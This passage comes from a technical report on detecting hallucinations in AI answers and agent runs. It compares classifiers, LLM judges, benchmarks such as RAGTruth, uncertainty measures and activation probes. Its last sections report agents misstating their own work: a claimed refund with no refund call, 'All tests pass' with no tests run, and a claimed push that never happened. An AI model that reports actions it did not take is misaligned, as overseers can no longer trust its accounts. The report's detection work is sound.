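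In the headphones example, the number test passes the wrong reply, "You have 60 days", because the policy contains a 60 in the rule for members. It fails the correct reply, "Your return window closed 10 days ago", because neither document contains a 10. Langfuse expects false alarms from calculated values and from dates that the model has reformatted. Its function also treats a hyphen before a digit as a minus sign. If the order record gives the delivery date as 2026-11-14, the function extracts −14 and therefore flags a reply that mentions "14 November".

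Langfuse therefore uses the test only to pick out answers for a closer check. One of the baselines in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) is a similar set of rules that checks for mismatched numbers and patterns typical of fabricated citations. Rules like these are good at catching a figure or link that appears nowhere in the evidence, but they can't catch a real figure applied to the wrong customer.

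### Small classifiers: HaluGate

A trained classifier can take account of meaning and still be fast. *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a pipeline for checking answers against tool results, built by vLLM, an open-source project for running language models. HaluGate's three models are all versions of ModernBERT, an encoder (a type of model that labels text instead of writing it).

The first model decides whether the user's message calls for a factual answer. A request for a poem about autumn, for example, skips the remaining stages, which would only flag unsupported claims in the poem. On validation data, this model was right 96.4% of the time.

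For a factual question, software combines the question, the answer and the tool results, which serve as evidence, into one sequence. For each token in the answer, the second model estimates the probability that the evidence does not support it. HaluGate flags tokens whose probability is above a threshold, 0.8 by default, and merges neighbouring flagged tokens into a span of text (unrelated to the spans in a trace).

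The third model checks entailment. It takes the evidence as a premise and a flagged span as a hypothesis, and labels the pair as contradiction, neutral or entailment. If the label is entailment, the evidence supports the span and HaluGate drops the flag. In vLLM's example, the tool output gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, while the answer gives 1950 and 500 metres. The model labels both figures as contradictions. The headphones example is harder because the model would have to connect an empty membership line in one document with a condition in another.

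The four stages have median times of 12, 1 (for extracting the tool results), 45 and 18 milliseconds, which add up to 76. Their 99th percentiles add up to 162 milliseconds. The second model takes longer as the evidence grows, from about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens to about 365 for 16,000.

vLLM reports that this second model alone reaches an F1 of 59%. F1 combines precision P and sensitivity S into one number, 2PS / (P + S), and is high only when both are high. vLLM's gloss is that the model misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. The figure probably measures flagged text, though, and not flagged answers. HaluGate's detector follows the design of LettuceDetect, and Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, report an F1 of 58.9% for their larger model when they count overlapping characters, but 79.2% when they count an answer as flagged if it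 contains at least one flagged span. A detector that marks half of a false sentence has still found the false answer.

The entailment stage checks only text that the detector flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't raise sensitivity. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the combined stages. It also tried using a single model to find and classify errors in one pass, but that model's F1 was only 21.7%.

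### LLM judges: Datadog's prompt

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the evidence, the question, the answer and instructions on what to look for. It then writes an assessment that ordinary software can parse. In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier explain how the monitoring company Datadog built such a judge for live traffic.

The prompt instructs the judge to list every disagreement between the answer and the evidence. Each entry needs a quotation from the evidence, a quotation from the answer, and a type. A contradiction directly conflicts with the evidence. An unsupported claim has no basis in the evidence, because it either draws on outside knowledge or stretches a conclusion too far. The judge can also label an entry as an agreement, which lets it withdraw an objection if copying out the two quotations reveals no conflict. Ordinary code then determines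 from the finished list whether to flag the answer.

In the headphones example, a correct entry would pair the 30-day rule and the missing membership with "You have 60 days" and label it a contradiction. A claim about warehouse times, which neither document mentions, would be unsupported. Datadog's customers can choose to flag contradictions, unsupported claims or both. *Detect hallucinations in your RAG LLM applications with Datadog LLM Observability*, by Eom and Biswas, shows a similar contradiction in the product, where an answer gives the fee for returning a couch as $50 and the source gives $200. Eom and Biswas say flags appear within minutes.

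Datadog's prompt labels the evidence "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer" to make clear that the evidence has authority. Datadog also uses two model calls. In the first, the judge writes freely and is told to criticise its own reasoning and consider other readings. In the second, a smaller model converts the result into a fixed format, while software assigns zero probability to any token that would break the format. Biswas and Vernier keep the calls separate because having to follow a strict format while reasoning can make a model's reasoning worse.

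They decided against regenerating the answer several times to check whether the versions agree, because the extra model calls often raise costs five- to tenfold. They also decided against small classifiers, which they believe begin to fail when the evidence is long and the answer involves several steps of reasoning. vLLM takes the opposite side, arguing that judges are slow, favour longer answers and can give different verdicts on the same input. Each is defending its own product, so shared test data offers a better comparison.

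### RAGTruth

The usual test set is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 answers that six language models wrote from supplied text, with no planted errors. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved web passages, described a restaurant or bar from a structured record and customer reviews, and summarised news. Two people annotated each answer independently and marked the exact words that the source contradicted or did not support. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on the exact words. A third reviewer examined larger disagreements.

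Testing on natural errors matters because planted ones can be far too easy to detect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that scored an F1 of 99.6% on a dataset in which a model had been told to write the wrong answers. The same method scored only 67.1% on the question-answering portion of RAGTruth.

The table compares detectors on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers, 943 of which contain a hallucination. The specificity column follows from the other figures.

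| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large version (Kovács and Recski) | 80.4% | 78.1% | 90% |
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth, best of five runs (Mulakkayala and colleagues) | 80.8% | 78.5% | 90% |
| GPT-4o with Datadog's prompt (Biswas and Vernier) | 78.8% | 83.3% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt from the company Patronus AI (Biswas and Vernier) | 90.5% | 68.1% | 96% |
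| Lynx, an 8-billion-parameter judge from Patronus AI (Biswas and Vernier) | 63.7% | 86.1% | 74% |

LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters and performs about as well as a language model more than thirty times its size. The two GPT-4o rows differ only in the prompting method. Datadog's prompt catches 15 more of every 100 hallucinated answers than the Patronus prompt but raises roughly three times as many false alarms, so the choice of prompt partly sets the threshold for flagging an answer.

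The precision figures would not apply to most companies, because a third of these test answers are hallucinated. If only 5% of the shop's replies were hallucinated, a detector with 78.5% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag some replies incorrectly, and only about 29% of those it flagged would be hallucinated.

Scores on RAGTruth have moved little in two years. A trained judge called RAG-HAT reached an F1 of 83.9% in 2024. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, report 81.8% for a two-billion-parameter successor to LettuceDetect. What has improved is prompting without special training: in 2024 GPT-4 managed 63.4%, against 81.0% for Datadog's method. (A probe that reads a second model's internal activations also does well, with an AUROC of up to 0.894 in *Grounding Probes* (2026).)

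One likely reason for the plateau is that the labels are incomplete. Yu and colleagues had a language model audit the test answers, and two authors reviewed the 1,546 cases where it disagreed with the original annotation. They found hallucinations in 676 answers where the annotators had marked none. Many were small. In one source, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, but the answer had "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another answer changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe.

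On the revised labels, LettuceDetect's sensitivity falls to 54.5%, with a precision of 90.7%. Yu and colleagues' claim-by-claim system reaches a sensitivity of 92.0% and a precision of 78.1% with GPT-4o mini as the judge. With the stronger GLM-4.7, its sensitivity rises to 99.2% and its precision falls to 66.3%. The comparison somewhat favours their system, because they also revised the labels and used a language model to choose which ones to revisit. But the errors they describe are real, and a detector trained on the old labels has learned to miss them.

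RAGTruth is also dated. Four models from 2023, three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral, generated 89% of its hallucinated answers. Current models' mistakes might be harder to detect.

### Newer tests

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers with much longer evidence, averaging 9,300 characters and reaching 94,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge without examples, had a precision of 60.1% and a sensitivity of 82.1%. A seven-billion-parameter model trained for the task did slightly worse on both, at 58.1% and 77.2%. *SIRIN* (2026) found the opposite in one comparison, where a trained four-billion-parameter judge reached an AUROC of 0.870 and GPT-5.4-mini, given only instructions, reached 0.846. These gaps are small enough that a company without labelled examples loses little performance by starting with a prompted judge.

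When prompted judges fail on this kind of material, they tend to flag too much. *LEMON* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter judge to label answers in the style of RAGTruth, and a manual review of a sample found that its errors were mainly false alarms and that clear misses were rare. Judges also differ greatly in how often they flag hallucinations. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave the same 916 automatically corrected answers to several judges, and one flagged hallucinations in 65.2% of the answers and another in 97.7%.

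The headphones reply is based on tool results instead of retrieved articles, and detectors don't transfer well between the two. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the agent called the right tool, got the right result and still wrote a bad answer. Detectors trained only on document-based data performed poorly, and training on tool results closed much of the gap. Kovács and colleagues found something similar with output from programming tools. Their trained detector reached an F1 of 71.9% for locating the false text, compared with 33.1% for a general-purpose judge with 120 billion parameters. Both test sets contain many planted errors, so the absolute scores may overstate how well the detectors work in practice.

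*ToolHACE* also has a category for answers that leave out something the user needed. Suppose the shop's agent had replied, "Returns are accepted within 30 days, or 60 for members." The policy supports every claim in that reply, so a claim-by-claim check would pass it, even though it doesn't tell the customer that her return window has closed.

### Where the method strains

"Your return window closed ten days ago" is a correct inference, but neither document contains that sentence. A judge has to subtract 30 from 40 before it can label the claim as supported. Judges often fail at the equivalent task in programming. Kovács and colleagues asked detectors to check code that fixed a reported bug, and general-purpose judges flagged correct new lines as fabricated because those lines weren't in the original files. One specialised checker, MiniCheck-7B, had a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of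 50% on a set where half the answers were hallucinated, the same scores it would get by flagging every answer.

Judges can also accept inferences that the source doesn't support. In one example that Yu and colleagues examined, the source reported that a fraternity suing a magazine would need to establish damages, but the answer asserted that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". Their own system still misses some of these shifts because it treats hedged and firm statements on the same topic as equivalent. At the shop, the agent might make a similar error by promising a refund by Friday when the policy says only that refunds usually arrive within five days.

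**Conflicting sources.** If the search returns both the current policy, which gives 30 days, and an old page that gives 45, each page supports one figure and contradicts the other. Yu and colleagues' window rule lets any contradiction override support, so it initially marks both "30 days" and "45 days" as contradicted. The final reading can correct this, but Yu and colleagues list false alarms on conflicting or repetitive evidence among their system's recurring failures. Datadog's "expert advice" label doesn't resolve the conflict, since it covers both pages. The judge needs a conflict policy, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* calls it, such as an instruction that the most recent page prevails.

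Answers are harder to check against very long evidence. On TRIVIA+, the prompted judge's F1 fell from 71.2% when the evidence was under 1,000 characters to 62.1% when it was over 5,000, and the trained model's fell from 72.5% to 50.4%. People find long evidence hard too, and individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six opinions per sentence. Splitting the evidence helps only if the pieces are large enough. When Yu and colleagues reduced their windows from 25 sentences to 15, precision fell from 77.2% to as low as 63.6%.

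An answer may include a claim that is probably true but missing from the evidence. In RAGTruth, for example, an answer may state that a restaurant takes credit cards when nothing in the record mentions payment. The annotators marked such claims as hallucinations because RAG applications usually instruct the model to stick to its sources, but added the tag `implicit_true` so that others could count them differently. Datadog's option to ignore unsupported claims serves the same purpose, but it would also let through an invented delivery time or discount, so it is a poor choice for a shop.

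Blank fields raise a related problem. When a RAGTruth record had no value for, say, outdoor seating, some models wrote that there was none, and the annotators counted this as baseless. The shop's order record might likewise have an empty membership field instead of the word "none". Whether the record then contradicts the 60-day reply or merely fails to support it depends on what an empty field means in that database, so someone has to explain that meaning in the judge's prompt.

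### Time and cost per answer

| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number matching | Negligible | No model call |
| LettuceDetect | 17–33 ms, from a rate of 30–60 answers a second | Share of one GPU |
| HaluGate | 76 ms median, 162 ms at the 99th percentile | Ordinary processor |
| LLM judge on the company's own hardware (vLLM's estimate) | 0.5–2 s | GPU time |
| GPT-4 as judge (vLLM's estimate) | 2–5 s | $0.01–0.03 |
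| Claim-by-claim checking with GPT-4o mini (Yu and colleagues) | Not reported | $0.0104 |

vLLM doesn't explain how it arrived at its figures for judges, and GPT-4 is an old and expensive model. Yu and colleagues measured their cost over 2,675 answers. With n claims and K windows their method needs n(K + 1) tests per answer, plus the calls that split it, yet with a cheap model it costs about as much as vLLM's low estimate for a single GPT-4 verdict. For a shop that sends 100,000 replies a month, that is about $1,040.

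Langfuse recommends running the free rules on every reply, and the judge on the replies they flag plus a sample of the rest. It says that sampling 5 to 10% of traffic is usually enough to follow a trend. If number matching were the only rule, the headphones reply would pass, and the judge would check it only if it were in the sample. At that sampling rate, at least 90% of such replies would never be judged.

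## What can be checked when there is no evidence to compare the answer with?

Before buying the headphones, another customer asks the shop's agent whether they will survive a run in the rain. The agent replies, without looking anything up, "They have an IPX7 rating, so rain is fine." IPX ratings grade water resistance, and the headphones are actually rated IPX2, which covers only light dripping. The trace contains no product page, so the answer can't be checked for groundedness.

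The trace shows that no tool call came before the reply, so the shop could flag every factual answer given without one and make the agent fetch the product page. This is usually the best remedy, but the page may not list a rating, and many agents answer general questions from memory by design. The other options are to measure the model's uncertainty or to find evidence.

Which of these checks a company can run depends on its access to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors use only the text the model writes. Gray-box detectors also use the probability the model gave to each token, and white-box detectors use its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

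### Semantic entropy

A model that has learned the answer to a question will usually give the same answer each time it is asked, while a model that is guessing may give different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this difference to detect confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the typical case, in which a model lacks the knowledge to answer, answers anyway, and contradicts itself when asked the same question again.

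Software first sends the model the same input several times, ten in this example. The temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, has to be above zero, or the ten answers will be nearly identical. For an agent, only the last model call needs repeating. A trace with full content capture contains the input to that call, so no tool has to run again.

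Next, the software groups the answers by meaning, so that "IPX7, so yes" and "Yes, the rating is IPX7" count as the same answer. An entailment model compares the answers in pairs, and the software groups two answers only if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "IPX7, with a two-year warranty" entails "IPX7" but adds a claim.

The share of answers in each group gives a probability p, and the semantic entropy is a sum over the groups:

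H = −Σ p log p

Suppose six of the ten answers give IPX7, three give IPX4 and one says the headphones have no water protection. With natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats,

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers disagreed, H would be ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten gave IPX7, there would be one group with p = 1, and H would be −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value, even though all ten answers would be false. Semantic entropy measures how consistently a model answers, so it misses any false answer that the model repeats.

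H also depends more on the question than on the particular reply. In the first case, H is 0.90 whether the customer received the answer that six samples gave or the answer that only one gave. Long replies need to be split into claims first, because ten paragraphs about the same headphones will nearly always differ in some detail and end up in ten groups.

### Other ways to compare samples

SelfCheckGPT scores the reply itself. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, an entailment model estimates the probability that each sampled answer contradicts each sentence of the reply. The software averages these probabilities over the samples for each sentence, and the highest average becomes the score for the whole reply. If the reply to the customer was "IPX7" and two of five samples give IPX4, the score is about 0.4. If the reply had been "IPX4", the score with the same samples would be about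 0.6.

*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a check that takes less computation because it only counts words. It estimates the probability of a word t as (count(t) + 1) / (N + |V|), where N is the total number of words in all the answers and |V| is the number of different words. A rating that appears in only one answer gets a low probability, which raises the score. The software also merges words whose meanings are very close. But counting is poor at separating "waterproof" from "not waterproof", because they differ by only one common word.

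A team can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. This takes one short extra call, but it works badly. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, Li and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.58 for stated confidence and 0.68 to 0.69 for three methods that compare samples.

### Token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Perplexity summarises the probabilities of the T tokens it picked:

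perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100%, and higher values mean less certainty. Calculating perplexity takes almost no extra compute because the model doesn't have to generate more answers.

Averaging over a reply's tokens can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose the model gave the "7" in "IPX7" a probability of 0.3 and each of the reply's 19 other tokens 0.95. The perplexity is 1.12. It would be 1.05 if the "7" had also had a probability of 0.95, and an unusual turn of phrase elsewhere in the reply could make as much difference.

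Self-evaluation uses the same token probabilities more directly. The model is asked whether its own answer is true, and the probability it gives to "true" becomes the score. Some hosted models don't return token probabilities. For these, Niu and colleagues mention using an open model to score the text, though its uncertainty may differ from the hosted model's.

Results conflict on whether semantic entropy works better than perplexity. In principle it should, because it ignores differences in wording. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that semantic entropy consistently outperformed token-level confidence in the original tests. But Li and colleagues found that perplexity did better, averaging between 0.65 and 0.73 across their four main models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for semantic entropy.

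The version of semantic entropy tested may partly explain its poor results. It uses five samples and weights each by its total probability instead of counting them equally. A sample whose log-probability is 5 higher than another's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight. Differences of that size can easily arise in long answers. One sample then dominates, and the entropy falls towards zero however much the samples disagree. On mathematics problems, where the model writes out its steps, semantic entropy scored 0.51 on Llama-3.1-8B, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 with the same samples. Counting samples equally avoids this problem and doesn't require token probabilities.

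### Probes

To build a probe, a team collects answers labelled true or false, runs the model over each one, saves the activations from one or more layers, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from them. SAPLMA, a 2023 design, uses activations from a single layer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that SAPLMA came close to its best performance on factual questions with 250 labelled answers.

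A customer of a closed model cannot probe its activations, because the provider does not return them. The closest substitute is to pass the finished answer through an open model and probe that model's activations. This tests how the open model processes the answer, not what happened in the closed model when it generated the answer.

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B. The times below include any extra generation.

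| Method | Access needed | Extra model calls | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | 0.11 s |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Text | 5 | 4.4 s |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus token probabilities if weighted | 5 | 4.4 s |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | None | 0.05 s |
| Self-evaluation | Token probabilities | 1 | 1.7 s |
| SAPLMA | Activations, plus labelled answers for training | None | 0.05 s |

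Sampling methods take up nearly all their running time generating the five extra answers. With a 70-billion-parameter model, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that SAPLMA takes 0.11 seconds per answer, while SelfCheckGPT with ten samples takes about ten minutes of GPU time. Commercial systems generate text far faster than that, but SelfCheckGPT would still be much slower than SAPLMA.

### Searching for new evidence

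A detector can also search for evidence itself, including evidence the agent never fetched. *Lynx* (2024), the paper behind Patronus AI's judge, mentions a proposal by Wei and colleagues to give an LLM judge access to Google Search for scoring long answers. For the headphones, the software would extract the claim about the rating, search for the product's name with "water resistance", and have a judge compare the claim with the results. If the manufacturer's page gives IPX2, the judge can label the claim contradicted. This can catch an error that the model makes every time, because the verdict doesn't depend on the model's certainty.

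Checking a claim with a public search depends on what the search finds. An older version of the headphones may have the same name and a different rating, and shops copy each other's mistakes. If the search finds nothing relevant, the claim remains unsettled. A public search also can't establish whether a customer is a member, and a query that includes her order details would send them to another company. Each claim needs at least one search and one call to the judge. A shop would do better to search its own product database first.

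### PARALLAX and the leaked answers

Published scores for detectors that work without evidence are often high, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the apparent progress comes from how researchers construct the tests. They ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and four methods on two datasets with 11 other open models. The 12 models had between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters.

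In four of the datasets, Hussain and Kantarcioglu put both a correct answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt. To measure how much this helps a detector, they built a baseline that only compares the wording of the two answers and uses nothing from inside the model. On HaluEval, one of the four, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98, and their own probe, DRIFT, reached 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers instead, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

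That fall is better evidence than the 0.98. The baseline has the correct answer to compare with, which a live detector never does, so its score mainly shows that the right and wrong answers use different words. The fault also lies in the prompts, not the dataset. *HaluEval* (2023) used ChatGPT to write deliberately false answers, and a tester can keep these out of the prompt. *CHORD* (2026) gives the model the background passage and the question, and uses the false answer only for scoring.

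Hussain and Kantarcioglu put more trust in HaluBench, where they report no leaked answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, and both averaged about 0.88 over the 12 models. DRIFT's gain of 0.004 on Llama-3.3-70B comes from a much more elaborate method, which takes four layers, forms all six pairs, and feeds the classifier 49,164 numbers describing how the activations change within each pair. Among the methods that need no labels, SelfCheckGPT scored only 0.54, but several others reached 0.67, which is poor but better than guessing, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe these methods as near chance.

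According to *Lynx*, the paper that introduced HaluBench, the dataset has about 15,000 examples. About 10,000 come from HaluEval and 900 from RAGTruth. Another 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets, where GPT-4o produced the false answers by making small changes to correct ones. The labels for these 4,000 depend on whether the answer was changed, and expert annotators checked 200 of them, with an agreement of 0.94. HaluBench has also been described as a collection of freely generated answers labelled by an automatic judge, which does not match this account.

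None of the 12 models wrote these answers, so the probes may have learned to distinguish reference answers written by people from false ones that ChatGPT or GPT-4o wrote on request. Two of the study's results suggest this. The wording baseline scores 0.77 on HaluBench, and a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scores higher on HaluBench (0.725) than on any other dataset, including a portion of HaluEval not used in training (0.640). A score of 0.91 on such answers is therefore weak evidence that a probe would catch the shop's agent inventing a rating.

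### Who wrote the RAGTruth answers?

The study's most discouraging results are on RAGTruth, the human-annotated dataset of answers from supplied text, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu say every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57. But their full results include scores outside that range, with 0.78 for a probe on how much the activations vary between samples and 0.39 for PRISM, another supervised probe.

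The larger problem is that Llama-3.3-70B, the only model that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on RAGTruth, wrote none of the dataset's answers. Those came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models, according to both Niu and colleagues and *LUMINA* (2025). If Llama-3.3-70B read the stored answers, its activations reflect how it processed other models' text. If it wrote new answers, the human labels don't apply to them, and scores near chance would be expected. Neither version tests whether a model's activations reveal its own hallucinations. That test requires labels for the model's own answers. *LUMINA* uses one such set, which another team made for Llama-3-8B.

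A probe can also work on text that another model wrote, and the one in *Grounding Probes* did well on such text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's poor result may be partly due to having only about 400 RAGTruth answers to train on.

The paper also specifies a temperature of zero for all generation, which contradicts its description of ten random samples per question. If the samples were identical, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy would have nothing to measure, and that alone could put them near chance, though the 0.78 for varying activations suggests that at least some samples differed. DRIFT's score on MedHallu, a medical dataset, is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The warning about leaked answers still holds despite these problems, but they leave the claim that every method fails on RAGTruth unsupported.

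### OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues avoided the authorship problem by having each model write its own answers on 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini, given the reference answers, then labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and every detector scored the same answers. The four main models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

On RAGTruth's tasks, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 depending on the model, perplexity between 0.62 and 0.74, and semantic entropy between 0.51 and 0.61. Activations and token probabilities therefore carry some information about hallucinations in answers based on documents.

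Li and colleagues also ran some tests on Llama-3.3-70B, so their results can be roughly compared with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's on the same model. The comparison below uses TruthfulQA, a dataset whose questions invite common misconceptions. The two studies used different answers, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu took theirs from the dataset.

| Detector | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Li and colleagues |
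|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| MIND, a probe | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Token probabilities | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| HaloScope, a probe | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The gap for MIND probably comes from the training labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their version on labels that software had estimated from the model's uncertainty, while Li and colleagues used the benchmark's labels. The studies therefore both suggest that labelled examples matter more than access to activations. Averaged over all 17 datasets, SAPLMA and MIND scored between 0.73 and 0.78. CCS, which also reads activations but learns without labels, scored between 0.57 and 0.60, below plain perplexity. Both studies also found that SAPLMA, the oldest of these supervised probes, performs well compared with its successors.

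Probes did best on a task close to what agents do, in which the model was given a list of tools and a user's request and had to write the correct tool call. The SAPLMA probe separated correct calls from incorrect ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.83 for perplexity.

OpenHalDet's labels come from a small model, so a probe that learns from them may also learn that model's mistakes. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) assembled 900 human-labelled answers to audit such automatic labels. Two people working independently still disagreed on some answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

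Li and colleagues also use the test labels to decide whether a high or a low score counts as a warning. This keeps every AUROC at 0.5 or above and makes weak detectors look better than they are, especially on small test sets. On one programming dataset, where the test set for Llama-3.2-3B has 33 answers, random scores would average an AUROC of nearly 0.6.

The type of question makes a large difference. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA and on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions:

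| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.77 |

On trivia, comparing five samples works as well as a trained probe. Every method does worse on misconceptions, which models tend to repeat because their training text does, but the probe declines least. On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's measure of how much activations vary did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.27, because the false answers varied less than the true ones. If the shop's agent makes up a new rating each time, a few samples will probably reveal the error. But if the model was trained on hundreds of web pages that gave the headphones the wrong rating, the agent may repeat that rating in all ten samples, and its answer will look safer than a correct one about a less familiar product.

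## How are false steps found inside a long agent run?

In a longer version of the headphones run, the shop's agent reads the customer's order history at step 3 and writes in its notes, "Long-standing customer, so a member." The order record shows no membership. The agent then searches the help pages only for the members' terms, finds the 60-day rule, and tells her she can still return the headphones. A judge that compares this reply with the agent's notes and the page it retrieved will find support for every claim. To catch the error, the judge would have to compare the note with the order record.

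Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, describe a real run with the same problem. An agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video, couldn't find them, and supplied approximate ones. It later repeated them as its final answer, "1325, 1250". An LLM judge assessing that last step gave it a low score but wrote that it "correctly represents" the figures. A second judge, which assessed the whole run, called the answer fabricated.

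A run can also go wrong and still end in a true answer. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) built test workflows in which an agent might update the wrong order and correct it later. The order then has the right status, but the agent has made a change that nobody asked for.

### How small risks add up

If each step has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a 20-step run has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one false step. For a 100-step run, the chance is about 63%.

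Steps probably don't fail independently, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose 10% of customers have a confusing order record that gives each step a 10% chance of being false, and the rest carry no risk. The average is still 1% per step, but only 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 8.8%, of 20-step runs contain a false step. Errors also lead to further errors. Once the agent has wrongly noted that the customer is a member, its next few steps are likely to be wrong too, which adds false steps to a run that already has one.

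The risk of an error may also change during a run. In the 486 failed runs that annotators examined for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the errors responsible for the failures often came in the middle or late, after the agent had gathered a lot of information. But *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that such errors tend to come early in Who&When, another collection of failed runs. Multiplying one per-step error rate across a run therefore gives a rough estimate at best.

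### A refund that never happened

In another variant, the customer returned the headphones before the deadline and asks about her refund. The agent replies, "I've refunded $80 to your card." The trace contains an order lookup and a policy search, but no call to `issue_refund`, the shop's refund tool.

This is one of the easier hallucinations to catch, because ordinary software, not the model, records which tools ran. The check extracts each claim that the agent did something, then maps the claim to a tool ("refunded" to `issue_refund`) and the details to arguments (her order number and $80). It then searches the traces of the whole conversation for a matching call, since the agent could have issued the refund while handling an earlier message.

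| What the record shows | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| No refund call | Nothing in the record supports it |
| A refund call that returned an error | The refund did not go through |
| A successful call for $30 | The amount is wrong |
| A successful call for $80 on another order | The agent refunded the wrong purchase |
| A successful call for $80 on her order | The record supports it |

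The software also has to match each call with its result. The agent program OpenClaw logs every call with an identifier and logs the result with the same identifier and an error flag, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

Even a default trace would show that no refund tool ran. If a refund did go through, the trace would omit the amount and the order. The call would then be covered but not recoverable, in the terms of *Auditable Agents* (2026).

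A missing log entry does not prove that an action never happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. At the shop, a warehouse system might issue refunds automatically when a parcel arrives, without any entry in the agent's log. The payment system's records would show whether a refund was issued.

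### Tests of claim matching

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a system that creates a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the number of results, key facts such as prices, and hashes of the input and output. The model can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the signing key. It has to tag each claim in its reply with the receipt that supports it, and software compares the claim with the receipt.

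The test used 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of them with a planted hallucination. The system caught 94.2% of references to calls that never took place, 87.6% of wrong counts, and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Checking a reply took less than 15 milliseconds. But the planted references cited call identifiers that did not exist, which a simple lookup can expose. A real agent may write "I've refunded $80" without citing a call. Models also left out the required tags in 8% to 15% of replies, and the system treats all those replies as ungrounded.

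Matching claims to tool calls is harder in real reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with their tool calls in a collection of 5,851 sessions. Rules could often match claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged the rest. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no push.

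The language model was a poor judge of these claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found 63 unsupported claims. The model had accepted 37 of them, so its sensitivity on this sample was only 41%. The researchers discarded its estimate of how often agents make unsupported claims.

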